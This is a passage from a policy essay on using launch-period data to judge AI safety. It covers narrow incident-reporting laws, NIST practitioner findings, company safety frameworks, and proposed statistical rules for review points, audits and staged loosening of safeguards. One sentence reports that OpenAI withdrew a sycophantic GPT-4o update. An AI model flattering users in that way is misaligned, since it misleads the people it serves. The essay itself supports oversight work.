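California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require incident reports to be published. Neither law sets out a way to estimate harm rates from early data.

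The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will include analysis of launch data.

When reporting rules are narrow, a regulator learns almost nothing about a model's safety from receiving no reports during its launch window. If an unsafe model would cause an average of 0.05 reportable events in that period, and a safe one 0.005, then receiving no reports is only 1.05 times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one.

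Broader reporting duties wouldn't necessarily solve this. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage participation or flood a reporting system with poor data. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of lesser harms. This design is good for finding new dangers but poor for establishing safety, because mandatory reports would be rare and nobody would know how likely a lesser harm was to be reported. Evidence of safety has to come from another source, such as a random audit.

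### What practitioners say is missing

The American standards agency NIST, which published the study by Rao and colleagues, asked practitioners what stops them from monitoring AI well. It held three workshops in April and May 2025 with over 250 participants from companies, universities, civil society and government, and reviewed 87 papers. The study lists problems but doesn't test solutions or measure how common each problem is. It is still useful evidence that no method already used throughout the field fills the gap in the law.

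Participants wanted standards for monitoring and said it was often unclear what to measure. They also lacked agreed thresholds for starting a review and baselines, meaning the normal levels of performance or harm against which to judge a change. Launch makes this problem worse because a baseline set during the first month reflects launch conditions. A company could then mistake the effects of returning to normal staffing for a deterioration in the system, or fail to notice a real deterioration.

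Some other gaps that Rao and colleagues report are also likely to be worst at launch. Companies often don't know whether their users are children, doctors or carers for the elderly. Human reviewers struggle to keep up when a system spreads quickly. Correct labels, which a company needs to tell good outputs from bad ones, are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic feedback surveys unless they are unhappy, so the replies can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong.

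When to monitor is still an open question. Participants asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and whether to do so on a schedule or after particular events. A paper in the review raised the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when a company could stop. There is a good case for using both a schedule and event triggers for launch data. Scheduled evaluations catch slow changes such as drift, but events such as the end of a free offer can change the harm rate overnight.

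Participants complained that monitoring is expensive, competition rewards speed, and companies have little reason to report incidents. Regulators can't easily make up for this with their own analysis. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone. A rule that asks companies for a few well-chosen numbers is more realistic than one that relies on regulators to reconstruct them.

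### Safety frameworks and looser safeguards

AI companies' safety frameworks link safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The 2025 frameworks of two leading companies allowed them to loosen safeguards, but not simply because a launch had been uneventful.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. It said it might relax them if further evaluation showed that the model was below the relevant capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements for a reason unrelated to its own model's capabilities, namely that a competitor had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies can rewrite their frameworks, and two examples don't establish what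 the whole industry permits.

It is reasonable to rely on capability tests to assess the risk of catastrophic misuse. Few people attempt it, those who do may need months, and a company may never learn of an attempt. Even with a dangerous model, a company should expect to record close to zero incidents during the launch window, so the absence of incidents can't justify removing a safeguard. A single confirmed attempt that got past the safeguards would be a strong reason to tighten them.

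Launch data can be much more useful for judging how well a safeguard works. If a filter blocks 2,000 harmful requests and a random audit finds that it missed 20, the company can make a reasonable estimate of how often the filter misses the harmful requests people currently make, but it has little evidence about how the filter will handle methods that misusers have yet to invent.

Many decisions about launch conditions fall outside these frameworks. Usage limits, waiting lists, ordinary content filters and the number of reviewers mostly concern more common and less catastrophic harms. A quiet launch influences these decisions most, and it can be good evidence for them if the company works out in advance how much exposure it needs.

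### Rules for using launch data

The rules below are proposals. Some have precedents in medicines law or software testing, but none of the AI laws described above requires them in this form.

A company should record its launch conditions, including prices and offers, access rules, staffing, usage limits, classifier thresholds, and the date when each is due to change. Before launch, it should also write down how many recorded incidents it would expect from a safe system and from an unsafe one. Without those two numbers, it can't tell whether a lack of recorded incidents is evidence of safety, and it will be tempted to choose them after seeing the data.

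**Set review points by exposure and tenure.** If the recorded harm rate is *r*ᵤ for an unsafe system and *r*ₛ for a safe one, silence over *n* sessions favours safety by *e*^(*n*(*r*ᵤ − *r*ₛ)) to 1. To reach a ratio of *K* to 1, the company needs:

*n* = ln *K* / (*r*ᵤ − *r*ₛ)

Suppose a company wants a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of an incident rate of 1 per million sessions over a rate of 10 per million. It needs about 333,000 sessions without a recorded incident (ln 20, or about 3, divided by the difference of 9 per million). If launch conditions hide nine tenths of incidents, it needs about 3.3 million. To get the same evidence about safety for minors, if they account for 1% of sessions, it needs 333,000 sessions with minors, or about 33 million sessions in total.

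After a recorded incident, the company can keep its session count and raise the target. With a tenfold difference between the two rates, each incident is 10-to-1 evidence of danger, so it adds ln 10 divided by 9 per million, or about 256,000 sessions, to the target. If incidents occur more than once every 256,000 sessions on average, the target grows faster than the session count. This method is a simple version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to let factories stop inspecting a batch as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

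For harms that take time to develop, the company should count only sessions from people who have used the system long enough to be affected. If it is worried about dependence that develops over three months, the 333,000 sessions should come from people who have used the system for at least that long. The company should also include people who have stopped using the system, where it can still reach them.

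**A company should reopen its analysis when price, access or staffing changes.** It knows in advance when many of these changes will happen and can schedule a review for each. It can also set triggers for changes it didn't plan, such as a doubling in the share of sessions from any vulnerable group. After any such change, the earlier lack of warning signs should count only as far as the company can show that it still applies. Companies should do the same after a model update, though they are more likely to remember to.

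Reviewers should check the same number of randomly chosen sessions every month, using the same instructions, whether or not the product is in the news. Serious harm is usually too rare to measure this way, so they should look for more common warning signs, such as a model that fails to discourage someone from self-harm. If a warning sign occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions, an audit of 20,000 would find about 20, with a normal range of roughly 12 to 31. That is enough to notice if the rate triples. The audit budget should be separate from the launch budget so that the sample doesn't shrink when the extra launch staff leave.

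A company should loosen safeguards in steps, relaxing one at a time for a random share of users and comparing them with everyone else. The share has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a month and records 10 incidents per million. If loosening a safeguard doubles that rate, a one-month trial on 10% of sessions has about an 84% chance of detecting the increase, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. A trial on 1% has only about a 14% chance, so detecting no increase in that trial is little reason to move to the next step.

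Both groups need equally thorough audits, especially if the safeguard is a team of reviewers who also record harm. The company should keep monitoring after the last step of the rollout, because random assignment can't reveal effects that depend on everyone having access, such as criminals deciding the service is now worth attacking.

The company should decide before each step what result would make it reverse that step. It can quickly reverse a change to a service it runs itself, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall a model whose weights are public, as a participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues. Publishing the weights also removes the company's filters, usage limits and logs all at once, so a period without incident as a hosted service is weak grounds for publishing them.

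**Regulators should ask for exposure and launch conditions with every incident report.** The EU's template for monitoring plans, due in September 2027, could include fields for the number of sessions, the main user groups, their tenure, the staffing level and the next planned change in access. It could also ask providers to explain how they estimated the probability that an incident is recorded. Periodic reports on medicines already include estimates of exposure. If a provider leaves the fields blank, regulators shouldn't treat its lack of incidents as evidence that its system is safe, though it may be.
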